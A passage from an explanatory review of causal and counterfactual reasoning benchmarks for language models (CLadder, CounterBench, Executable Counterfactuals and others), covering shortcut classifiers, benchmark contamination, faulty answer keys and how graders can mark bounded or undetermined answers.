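With reasoning, the newer model correctly answers about nine in ten questions of every third-rung type. Of these types, deterministic counterfactuals gain the most from reasoning, 21 points, which makes sense because these puzzles have to be solved one rule at a time.

The lowest-scoring question type is collider bias, which isn't counterfactual. A collider-bias question might say that talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions and are negatively correlated among those admitted, then ask whether talent affects effort. The answer is no, because selection alone creates the correlation, since less talented students needed more effort to get in.

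Differences of a few points between high scores mean little. Dai and colleagues checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems in eight, such as missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key.

### CounterBench's invented words

CounterBench consists entirely of deterministic counterfactuals. It has 1,200 yes-or-no questions, half with each answer, about chains of five to nine events with names such as Ziklo and Blaf. One question has these rules:

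- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb.
- Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox.

Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. In one printed response, a model using CausalCoT overlooked the "absence of" in the second rule, concluded that Plog would not occur, and answered no.

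CounterBench (Chen et al.) compares ordinary prompting and CausalCoT with its own method, CoIn. CoIn prompts the model to extract the rules, infer what it can from the observations, make the imagined change, work forwards one event at a time, and check the result against every rule. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the five types of question.

| Type | What the question adds | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
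|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One event removed | 50.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| Joint | Two events changed together | 50.4 | 80.8 | 90.0 |
| Nested | A second supposition on top of the first | 54.8 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| Conditional | An observed event | 54.4 | 72.4 | 89.6 |
| Backdoor | An earlier event that also influences the supposed cause | 54.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 |

Most of the ten models scored about 50% with the ordinary prompt, and some gave the same answer to nearly every question. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68%. CoIn raised the four strongest models to about 90% but did not improve the two oldest. Two doctoral students trained in causal inference took four hours to answer a sample of 200 questions and averaged 97.75%.

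The ordinary scores probably measure how well models answer without written working more than how well they reason about counterfactuals. The one ordinary response printed as an example is just "No", and few people could follow nine invented events in their heads. Clarke and colleagues also asked for one-word answers and found models from 2026 near chance. Dai and colleagues got 66% from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

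CoIn's advantage over CausalCoT is also hard to attribute. CoIn's prompt includes several worked examples in the benchmark's own format, so the gain could come from the examples rather than from the five steps. The advantage may carry over to other questions, since CoIn scored 79% on CLadder's counterfactual questions, against 65% for CausalCoT and 64% for the ordinary prompt.

The observation in a conditional question can be read as belonging to the actual world, where abduction normally starts, or to the imagined one, where Chen and colleagues' notation places it. A worked example in their prompt makes sense only on the second reading. In it, pexu causes kraz, pexu without kraz causes hwax, and someone is hwax. This is impossible in the actual world, because pexu always causes kraz, but possible if we imagine that kraz is absent. Dai and colleagues also classify CounterBench's questions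 as ambiguous.

### Hiding a number in a program

Vashishtha and colleagues name CounterBench among the tests that require no abduction. The programs in their own *Executable Counterfactuals* contain a hidden number that affects the output, so the solver normally has to infer it.

One of their programs draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose an input of 16 gave 19. What would an input of 10 have given?

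1. Abduction: since x was above 15, the output was either 16 + r or 16 × r. Only r = 3 gives 19.
2. Action: change x to 10 and keep r = 3.
3. Prediction: the program now takes its other branch and returns 3 − 10 = −7.

Many of the programs return only the remainder after a division, so several hidden numbers fit the same observation. If this program returned the remainder after dividing by 5, and an input of 16 gave 3, then the hidden number r could be 2 or 8. An input of 20 would give 2 if r is 2 and 0 if r is 8, so the answer is both 2 and 0.

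Each problem has an interventional version, which uses the same program and the same change of input but reveals the hidden number. Comparing accuracy on the two versions shows how much having to infer that number hurts performance. Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy is 25 to 40% lower on the counterfactual version for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Models without extended reasoning mostly solved less than 10% of the counterfactual problems with "while" loops but often more than 70% of the interventional versions.

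Loops are hard because the solver has to work backwards through every repetition. In one printed problem, an input of 10 produced 36, and 9 is the only whole number consistent with that result. Confirming this takes ten passes through the loop for each candidate, while finding the counterfactual output, 23, then takes only eight.

The counterfactual twin is harder because the solver must infer a hidden state and do more arithmetic. Exact-match scoring adds to the difficulty, since a solver who finds only one of two valid outputs fails. On the simplest programs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61% by exact match but 79% on a measure that gives partial credit.

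Vashishtha and colleagues built similar twins from school-style word problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 93% to 69% on these, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 95% to 82%. But hiding a number in a problem doesn't guarantee that the solver must infer it. In one problem, catering trays cost $68 each with a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the solver must find what eleven would have cost. The intended solution is to infer a fee of $0.50 and use it to reach $648.78. However, the total is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing by six and multiplying by eleven gives the same answer without finding the fee.

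### Training on one kind of program

Vashishtha and colleagues also trained small models on programs with simple if-else branches and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of programs. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions from the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning rewarded only exact matches. The table gives exact-match percentages.

| Model | Simple if-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
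|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), the teacher | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Reinforcement learning transferred better to every unfamiliar kind of program and to the word problems. When there were three hidden numbers, the trained 7B model matched a general-purpose model ten times its size. But it still failed on more than 90% of programs with loops, while its teacher solved 63%.

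Supervised fine-tuning had mixed effects on this model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, although the paper's summary reports that it lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell on loops and rose on longer programs and on those with three hidden numbers, but the training did not carry over to the word problems. The poor results may be due as much to the narrow training data as to the method. When Dai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on UniCo's much more varied questions, Qwen3-8B's score on *Executable Counterfactuals* rose from 60% to 80%.

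To see why models failed, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning on planning and execution. Larger untrained models calculated more accurately but did not plan better, and models trained with reinforcement learning planned best. However, the rating instructions count trying every possible value of the hidden number r as a failure to plan, even though this is a sound form of abduction when r has only seven possible values. The planning scores therefore partly measure whether a model used the preferred method.

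### RE-IMAGINE's altered CLadder questions

RE-IMAGINE, the program that rewrites existing benchmark problems, also produced three altered versions of CLadder. Two add irrelevant information. The third adds a supposition that changes a value, as in the altered maths problems, so the solver has to revise something already stated. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 20 points on this third version, even for the best model in each of the GPT, Llama and Phi families. Accuracy fell less on the two versions with irrelevant information.

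Faulty questions could explain part of the fall. Xu and colleagues checked their altered maths problems by hand and found that about 7% of those with a supposition were invalid. If the rate is similar for CLadder, faulty questions would leave most of the fall unexplained.

The result shows that models had trouble revising a problem they had just read, a skill that is useful in counterfactual reasoning but also in many other tasks. A failure of abduction can't explain this, because the supposition gives the new value explicitly. Xu and colleagues place such questions on the third level of their own hierarchy, which is only loosely based on Pearl's. If the original question is about an overall probability, supposing a different input adds a step but leaves it on Pearl's first rung.

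### When the third rung is harder

The tests differ most in what they leave for the solver to infer.

| Test | Does the question give all the facts needed? | Must the solver infer a hidden state from an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Yes, apart from faulty questions | Rarely |
| CLadder as altered by RE-IMAGINE | Yes, including the changed value | Rarely |
| CounterBench | Usually | Rarely |
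| *Executable Counterfactuals* | No, at least one number is hidden | Yes, except where a shortcut exists |
| UniCo's PN and PS questions | Not always, since some leave out the assumption about hidden coins | Yes |

CounterBench questions rarely require abduction, but some do. Suppose an early event causes X, and either that event or X is enough to cause Y. A question that asks whether Y would occur "if not X instead of X" implies that X did occur. The early event must therefore have occurred too, so Y would still happen without X. Inferring the early event from X is a small abductive step. It can arise only in backdoor questions, the type on which GPT-4o did worst under both structured prompts.

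Dai and colleagues measured how often questions labeled third-rung could be answered with a simpler calculation. When their program generated questions freely, this was true of 73.5% of questions about the effect on the treated, 95.5% of those about natural effects, and none of those about PN or PS. They then removed many of the simpler questions about the effect on the treated, but those about natural effects were much harder to filter out.

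Qwen3-8B's scores show how much this matters:

| Type of question | A simpler calculation is enough | It is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect (rung two) | 48.6 | 17.8 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 46.5 | 6.0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Natural direct effect | 7.8 | 1.8 |

When a question can be answered without adjusting for other causes, models score almost as well on the effect on the treated, a third-rung quantity, as on the average effect, a second-rung one. Both scores fall sharply when adjustment is needed, and the effect on the treated is then clearly harder. The need to adjust therefore affects scores more than the rung does.

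Natural effects were hard even in their simpler form. Training on UniCo raised the model's overall score from 13% to 51% on direct effects and from 7% to 43% on indirect ones, so part of the difficulty may have been that it didn't know the definitions. GPT-5.4-mini, without that training, scored 52% on direct effects, not far below its 58% on average effects.

Questions on different rungs of CLadder or UniCo also differ in their formulas, amount of arithmetic and familiarity, which confounds comparisons between rungs. The twins in *Executable Counterfactuals* avoid most of this because the program and the change of input stay the same and only the hidden number differs. They are the best evidence that inferring an unobserved state makes a question harder for these models, although the fall in scores overstates the effect because it also reflects extra arithmetic.

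## Whether high scores show counterfactual calculation

With reasoning switched on, the strongest models tested answer more than 90% of CLadder questions correctly. They may be calculating the answers or using learned regularities in how CLadder's program generates questions. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues argued that the regularities are the more likely explanation. They trained a simple classifier on the questions, deleted parts of the questions needed to calculate the answers, and tested the same models on a different benchmark.

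### A classifier that reaches 87%

Clarke and colleagues reduced each of their new CLadder questions to simple features. These include the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities in it, which of these is larger, the products of pairs of them, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appear. They left out the causal graph and the names of the variables, then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict yes or no from the features. The forest answered 86.8% of held-out questions correctly.

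That is better than any language model did without reasoning, the best being GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.4%. Only three runs scored above 90%, all with reasoning set to medium: GPT-5.2 (91.7%), GPT-5.6 Sol (93.5%) and GPT-5.5 (94.7%). The table compares the forest with GPT-5.5 by type of question.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
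| Overall probability of a variable | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |

The forest's score proves that shortcuts exist but not that language models use them, and the table gives some reason to doubt that they do. The easiest pattern in the benchmark is in the collider-bias questions, where the program sets the answer key from the wording alone: "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and "yes" if it asks whether it does not. A model that had learned the program's patterns should get these right. GPT-5.5 without reasoning got 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% even with reasoning.

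On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest is at chance, while GPT-5.5 scores 94% with reasoning and 70% without it. This 24-point gain is the best sign in these results that reasoning models calculate at least some of their answers, because recalling a memorised answer needs no reasoning. Memory could still explain some of the correct answers. The program's settings allow only 960 different questions of this type, and Clarke and colleagues used all of them, so the public releases probably contain many of the same ones.

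"Superficial" is also a harsh word for some of the forest's features. If nothing influences both treatment and outcome, the average treatment effect is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0), so the correct way to answer is to check which probability is larger. Clarke and colleagues show that this comparison, together with whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, is enough to answer nearly every question about average effects and effects on the treated. It works even on some questions that supply seven probabilities. The yes-or-no format makes this easier because only the direction of the effect matters. In the earlier example of a drug taken mostly by patients with severe cases, plain subtraction gave 2 points when the effect on the treated was 26, but both are positive and would earn the same mark.

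In an earlier search for shortcuts, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks. On nine of them, the classifiers' predictions matched the answer key noticeably more often than chance. According to Clarke and colleagues, the study placed CLadder among the benchmarks least susceptible to such shortcuts. The two results are compatible because counting words can't reveal which of two numbers is larger, while the forest receives that comparison as a feature.

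### Exposure to the benchmark

The forest learned from thousands of solved CLadder questions. Language models may have done so too, because the program and 41,748 sample questions have been public since 2023 and many repositories hold copies. To test the effect of exposure, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 solved questions and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, so the models reached these scores without writing out any working. Models of 3 billion and 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning surface patterns.

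Writing fresh questions doesn't remove this problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls it distributional contamination, meaning that the question is new but its pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. The paper lists regenerating the questions from a published program as one remedy, but that would fail for CLadder because the forest did well on newly generated questions.

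It is much less clear whether today's models did learn from CLadder. Models have certainly memorised some benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out test questions that were not in its prompt, and confirms this by matching them against the test set. Researchers can check for memorisation more systematically when they can see the probabilities that a model assigns to text. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) put other questions from the same benchmark in front of a test question and flagged the question as memorised if this made its text less probable. They flagged 28.2% of the GSM8K maths questions for Qwen3-4B, against 1.3% for an older model whose training data predate GSM8K. They flagged none of the questions in iGSM, a set of maths questions written by a program.

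Clarke and colleagues did not audit CLadder this way. They point out that scores rise with a model's release date and that the newer models were trained after CLadder came out. Newer models are also better at most other tasks, so the trend could reflect either exposure to CLadder in training or general improvement. They also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted, which suggests exposure but is a single observation about one model.

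### Deleting parts of the question

A typical CLadder question tells the reader to imagine a self-contained world, lists which variables affect which (the causal graph), gives some probabilities and then asks something. Clarke and colleagues deleted the opening, the causal graph, or both, and retested five frontier models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting the first probability, the second, or all of them lowered accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, though they had expected it to fall to 50%. Their description doesn't make clear whether the five models reasoned before answering.

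They also tested the effect of removing a single token (a word or part of a word) from a question. GPT-5.2 answered each question 100 times as written and 100 times with each token missing. On one question about an overall probability, it was right every time with the original wording, but almost never when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

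A model that was calculating the answer would not behave like this. However, Clarke and colleagues give these results the same label they use elsewhere for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In that mode the model scores 75% on questions about overall probabilities. With reasoning it scores 99%, so very few of those questions could be ones it gets right only 8% of the time. The token test therefore shows that GPT-5.2's answers without reasoning are fragile, but it is weak evidence about the runs that scored above 90%.

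### Questions that reduce to a lower rung

Deleting the graph may have little effect on scores because many questions can be answered without it. Dai and colleagues found that, before they filtered UniCo, most questions about the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) and about natural effects reduced to a lower rung, meaning that a simpler calculation gives the right answer. Such questions made up 57.9% of all second- and third-rung questions before filtering and 37.9% after.

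In the 80/30 drug trial, a coin flip decided who was treated, so the ETT question reduces to finding the average effect, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Someone who had never seen the graph would get this right by subtracting one recovery rate from the other.

Now suppose that patients choose for themselves, and that severe cases are more likely to take the drug.

| | Share of takers | Share of non-takers | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
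|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Among takers, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 48% recover, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 60% of non-takers. Subtracting these rates gives −12 points, which wrongly suggests that the drug did harm. Without the drug, only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 30% of the takers would have recovered, so the drug helped them by 18 points. This question does not reduce to subtracting the observed rates, and that shortcut gets even the yes or no wrong. Qwen3-8B did so badly on this kind of ETT question.

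The graph matters in the second example because the numbers alone don't show the direction of the arrows. If severity were a result of taking the drug instead of a reason for taking it, the correct answer from the same figures would be −12. A reader can usually infer the direction from the variable names, as with smoking and lung cancer. The names in CLadder's everyday stories often provide this clue. Repeating the deletion test on CLadder's questions with invented words would show how much the models relied on such clues.

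So a model that calculates properly could lose very little when the graph is removed, without having memorised anything. It is uncertain how much of the 0.6 to 4.2 point loss this explains, because Dai and colleagues counted reducible questions in UniCo but not in CLadder, which uses a different set of graphs.

Reducible questions can still be hard. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored low on the simpler natural-effect questions. Dai and colleagues count a natural-effect question as reducible if nothing else influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome, but the solver still has to know the effect's definition and sum over the intermediate variable's values.

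Their count for PN and PS was zero, because those questions condition on the outcome, which depends on the cause that the solver must imagine being different. But the zero partly reflects how they defined a reduction. With UniCo's independent hidden coins, the benchmark's answer for PN in the 80/30 trial is 0.7, which is also the share of untreated patients who did not recover. A solver could look up that first-rung number and be marked correct without any abduction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can miss shortcuts for some types of question.

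### Right answers without the numbers

None of this explains success when the probabilities are gone, since there is nothing left to subtract. Several other things could.

When only one probability is missing, 50% is the wrong benchmark because the remaining numbers still help predict the answer. Suppose a question asks whether a drug raises the recovery rate but omits the rate without the drug. If the rate with the drug is 90%, the answer is probably yes. If both rates were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a solver who said yes whenever the rate with the drug was above 50%, and no otherwise, would be right 75% of the time. CLadder's numbers don't follow that distribution exactly, but scores of 61% to 71% with one number missing are not evidence against calculation.

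Some questions, making up 15% of the set, are still answerable with every probability deleted: deterministic counterfactuals, collider-bias questions and questions about which variables to adjust for. If models got all of these right and guessed the rest, they would score about 7 points above chance, so these questions are at most part of the explanation.

The balance of yes and no answers may also contribute to high scores. Clarke and colleagues don't report this balance for their new questions. On one first-rung type, called explaining away, the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. Either the model consistently got these questions backwards or most of them have the same correct answer. If 85% of them do, always giving the more common answer on that type would add about 4 points to a model's overall score.

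Everyday plausibility is probably the largest factor. Without seeing any numbers, anyone would say that setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring. Clarke and colleagues found that the effects in each everyday story in CLadder's "easy" release have a consistent direction, so the story alone is often enough to predict the answer. Their own test questions came from the program's "common" settings, which may have the same regularity. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports scores from 90% to 100% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 when the stated facts agree with the models' existing knowledge. Names also affect answers when the question gives all the numbers. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) replaced the everyday names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁ and found that open models could change their answers, although the correct answer stayed the same.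 Yu read each answer from the first token, so the models could not write out any steps before answering.

But a model that relies on plausibility when the numbers are missing may still use them when they are given. Clarke and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-5.5 does. With reasoning and complete questions, it scored 94.2% on the easy release and 94.5% on the "hard" one, which reverses the usual directions. It scored 94.1% on questions with invented words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense. A model guessing from the story would have done much worse on the last three sets. The deletion test also required a yes or no, so a model could not answer that numbers were missing.

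### Faulty questions

Some answers make a model look worse or better at counterfactual calculation than it is. Dai and colleagues inspected 50 questions each from CLadder, CaLM and UniCo, and found eight faulty ones among those from CLadder.

| Benchmark | Not enough information | Ambiguous | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| CaLM | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| UniCo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample is so small that the true rate of faulty questions in CLadder could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The clean result for UniCo comes from the people who built it.

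In one CLadder question, a prisoner dies with probability 30% if the captain orders a release and 69% if the captain orders an execution. The question is whether the captain "negatively affects" the prisoner. The benchmark's answer is no, because the variable is the prisoner's death and the execution order makes death more likely. The question is ambiguous because most people would call being shot a negative effect.

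At least one CLadder question that Dai and colleagues print as lacking information can be answered. In it, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt. The only route from jyka to kwox runs through yupt, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is zero on the stated figures, and the answer key's "no" is correct. Dai and colleagues object that the question gives no probabilities for yupt, but the answer doesn't depend on them.

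The question with the wrong key could be more useful than the others. It gives zuph a probability of 52%, and uvzi a probability of 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The overall probability of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 41%, but according to the key, uvzi is more likely than not. A model that calculates will give a different answer from the key. A model that matched many such keys would almost certainly have been exposed to the answers, so a set of questions with wrong keys would be an easy way to test for exposure.

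### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

Models that can calculate counterfactuals should also do well on CounterBench, whose questions resemble CLadder's deterministic ones. Clarke and colleagues tested seven OpenAI models on it. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

The result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the models learned CLadder's patterns. Fine-tuning the four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions raised their CounterBench scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. Practice on CLadder evidently helps, so a frontier model that had learned the same patterns should have had some advantage, but none did. Clarke and colleagues also remark that the frontier models seem not to rely on the features that the forest uses. The forest's score is puzzling too. They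 describe it as transfer from CLadder, yet the forest did no better than chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals.

The prompt for a one-word answer is enough to explain most of the models' scores, because it left no room for written working. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B scored 50.4% on Clarke and colleagues' test and 68.3% on Dai and colleagues'.

The scores of the two runs that used reasoning are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% on CounterBench and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%, although both got more than 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. Perhaps their answers relied on a different meaning of "causes" from the benchmark's. In CounterBench an event happens exactly when its listed causes do, whereas in ordinary English "rain causes wet grass" can be true even if the grass under a tree stays dry or a sprinkler wets the grass.

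Dai and colleagues give an example in which this matters. Blaf causes Ziklo, either Ziklo or Blaf causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Blaf has a probability of 0.2, and we observed Trune. Would Lumbo occur "if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo"? The key is yes, but the answer depends on the reading:

- Under CounterBench's convention, Ziklo occurs only with Blaf, so Trune is proof that Blaf occurred. Without Ziklo, Blaf still causes Trune, and Lumbo follows.
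- If Ziklo can have other causes, it may have produced Trune by itself. Lumbo might then not occur without it, and the question has no definite answer.
- If the observation of Trune belongs to the imagined world, Trune occurs there by assumption and Lumbo follows, whatever happened to Blaf.
- A solver who ignores the observation is left with a 20% chance of Blaf, and would say no.

A capable model could therefore lose some marks by reading questions differently. This can't plausibly bring its score down to 50%, because many questions have the same correct answer on any reasonable reading. In the earlier question about Nuv and Wrox, for example, Wrox occurs with or without Druk, so it makes no difference whether Druk has causes that the question doesn't mention. GPT-4o also got 80% of the basic questions right with a step-by-step prompt that did not explain the convention.

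A general inability to do the calculation is also implausible, because much weaker models do better when they write out their steps. The two models may simply have given nearly the same answer every time. A constant answer scores 50% on CounterBench, as it did for several older models that Chen and colleagues tested. Clarke and colleagues report accuracy but not how often each model said yes, which would show whether this happened. A rerun that stated the convention and let the models write out their steps would also show whether they can do the calculation.

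## What a grader can check in a causal answer

A language model can score low because of mistakes in the answer key as well as its own, so graders need to know which answers they can fairly mark wrong. A causal question is gradeable if a grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one using only what the question states. If the stated facts allow a range of values, the right answer is that range.

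### What the question settles

How much a grader can check depends on what the question supplies.

| What the question supplies | Example | What the grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| A complete structural causal model | PN in the 80/30 trial, given CauGym's threshold rule for who recovers | One value, 0.625 |
| Data and assumptions that identify the quantity | The average effect in the trial | One value, 0.5 |
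| Data and assumptions that do not identify it | PN in the trial | The exact bounds, 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Data, but no agreement on the model | The effect on people who chose a drug, when severe illness could be a cause or a result of taking it | Only "if a cause, 18 points; if a result, −12" |

The threshold rule determines how each patient would respond, so it is enough to answer any question about a patient's response. The trial data alone don't determine individual responses, but every model that fits the data gives the same average effect.

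Bounds can be as definite an answer key as a single number, because a grader can calculate them without knowing which of the causal models that fit the data is true.

When people disagree about the causal model, a grader can check only whether each answer follows from its assumptions. In the severity example, both calculations are correct, and the recovery figures do not show whether severity affects drug use or drug use affects severity.

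### Six replies to one question

Suppose a benchmark question describes the 80/30 trial and asks for the probability of necessity (PN). The figures come from UniCo's independent coins, which make PN 0.7, but the question doesn't mention the coins. The table shows how six replies would score under five marking rules.

For the yes-or-no rule, the question is whether a treated patient's recovery more likely than not depended on the drug, and the grader infers a yes or no from the reply. A reply counts as within the bounds only if the trial allows every value it includes. The abstention rule accepts only a reply that declines to give any figures.

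| Reply | Matches the hidden 0.7 | Gives the right yes or no | Within the bounds | Equals the bounds | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.7 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.9 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 0 to 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Not determined" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

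The best answer is the range 0.625 to 0.875, but it satisfies no more of the rules than the single value 0.7. Nothing in the question supports choosing 0.7 over 0.65 or 0.8.

The yes-or-no rule gives full marks to 0.9, which is impossible. A solver can also get the direction right without calculating anything, which is one reason the models that Clarke and colleagues tested stayed above chance when numbers they needed were removed. But the rule correctly rejects "not determined" here, because every possible value of PN is above one half, which settles the yes-or-no question even though PN's exact value is not determined. If the question asked whether PN was above 0.75, "not determined" would be correct, and the author's "no" would depend on the unmentioned coins.

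A grader can reject a number that falls outside the bounds, but a number within them may still be wrong. A PN of 0.9 would mean that 72 of every 100 patients recovered only because of the drug, yet the untreated group shows that only 70 in 100 fail to recover without it. The check can't distinguish 0.625 from 0.7 because both lie within the bounds. It is also easy to pass by luck. A random guess between 0 and 1 would pass 25% of the time in this trial, and 80% of the time if the bounds ran from 0.2 to 1.

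Requiring the exact bounds suits this question best, but a cautious answer of 0.6 to 0.9 then scores no better than 0 to 1. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) instead reports how often its neural network's intervals cover the correct range and how wide they are. Both measures are necessary because the interval from 0 to 1 always covers the correct range. With ten data points, the paper's method and an older one both had almost perfect coverage, but the average interval was 0.70 wide for the paper's method and 0.92 for the older one.

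A grader can also check a single number if the solver states the assumption behind it. "0.625 if the drug never prevents recovery" and "0.7 if the outcomes with and without the drug are independent" are both correct, but 0.9 is wrong under any assumption that fits the trial.

Papers that use PN to study language models differ on whether to assume monotonicity. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) assumes it and calculates single values. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does not assume that it holds for a language model's reasoning, so it reports lower bounds. For the 80/30 trial, the monotonicity formula and the best lower bound both give 0.625, but PN equals 0.625 under monotonicity and is at least 0.625 without that assumption. On CauGym's lower-bound questions, a solver who wrongly thinks that PN must equal 0.625 still gets full marks.

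### When "not determined" is the right answer

The trial rules out a PN of 0.2 or 0.9 but does not determine a single value, and a model could reply "not determined" without reading the figures. Chen and colleagues made one CauGym test set by deleting two necessary probabilities from each question and telling models to write "LACK_CONDITION" if they could not solve it. Their GRPO model scored 86.5% on this set, but a model that always abstained would score 100%. The set is therefore informative only alongside answerable questions with the same instruction.

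The deletions don't always make a question unanswerable, either. One printed example asks for the upper bound on PS, the probability that a student with poor attendance and weak leadership skills would have had strong skills if their attendance had been excellent. In the original version, the formula gives about 1.68, which the cap reduces to 1. The shortened version gives only the share of students with excellent attendance who have strong leadership skills, 67.51%. Some causal models that fit this figure have a PS of 1, so the upper bound is still 1, but the grader would mark that answer wrong.

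A grader could ask for proof that a quantity is not determined, which a model that abstains by default could not supply. For the 80/30 trial, a solver could give the share of each type of patient in two populations. In one, the drug harms nobody and PN is 0.625. In the other, it harms 20% of patients and PN is 0.875. The grader can then add up the percentages to confirm that both populations fit the trial.

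### Hidden values and evidence-based keys

An answer key can come from the particular model that generated a question's numbers (a hidden-value key) or from all the models that fit the information in the question (an evidence-based key).

If one author used CauGym's threshold rule and another used independent coins, and neither said so, they could write identical questions about PN in the 80/30 trial with different answer keys. Any single number a solver gives would then be wrong under at least one key, and the correct range would be wrong under both.

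A grader that accepts any answer within 0.1 of 0.7 would still make mistakes. It would accept 0.61, which the trial rules out, and reject 0.85, which the trial allows.

A question writer can fix the question by stating the mechanism, which makes the hidden value the only correct answer. The question then tests whether a solver can apply an assumption, but no longer whether the solver notices that one is needed. Alternatively, the writer can calculate the answer key from every possibility consistent with the question, as *Executable Counterfactuals* does when it accepts the full set of possible outputs.

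### Marking the research design separately

Graders can also mark how a solver reached an answer. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) does this with 174 questions about 139 datasets, most from political science papers and the rest from textbooks. It scores identification, which means choosing a research design that could reveal the effect, separately from estimation, which means calculating the effect from the data.

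For identification, a solver must name the design, the causal quantity, the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, along with details such as the cutoff that determines who is treated. The grader accepts any list of adjustment variables that includes the necessary ones and leaves out harmful ones, such as those the treatment changes. The other items must match a reference answer.

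GPT-5.3, with reasoning and access to Python, chose the right type of design for 81.0% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 37.9%. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 83.3%. A grader that checked only the estimate would therefore have accepted at least 79 answers whose specifications were marked wrong.

The table shows results for four designs. The remaining question was about a randomised trial, and the model got it right.

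| Design | What it relies on | Questions | Design right | Whole specification right | Median error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Treated and untreated groups would have changed in parallel without treatment | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
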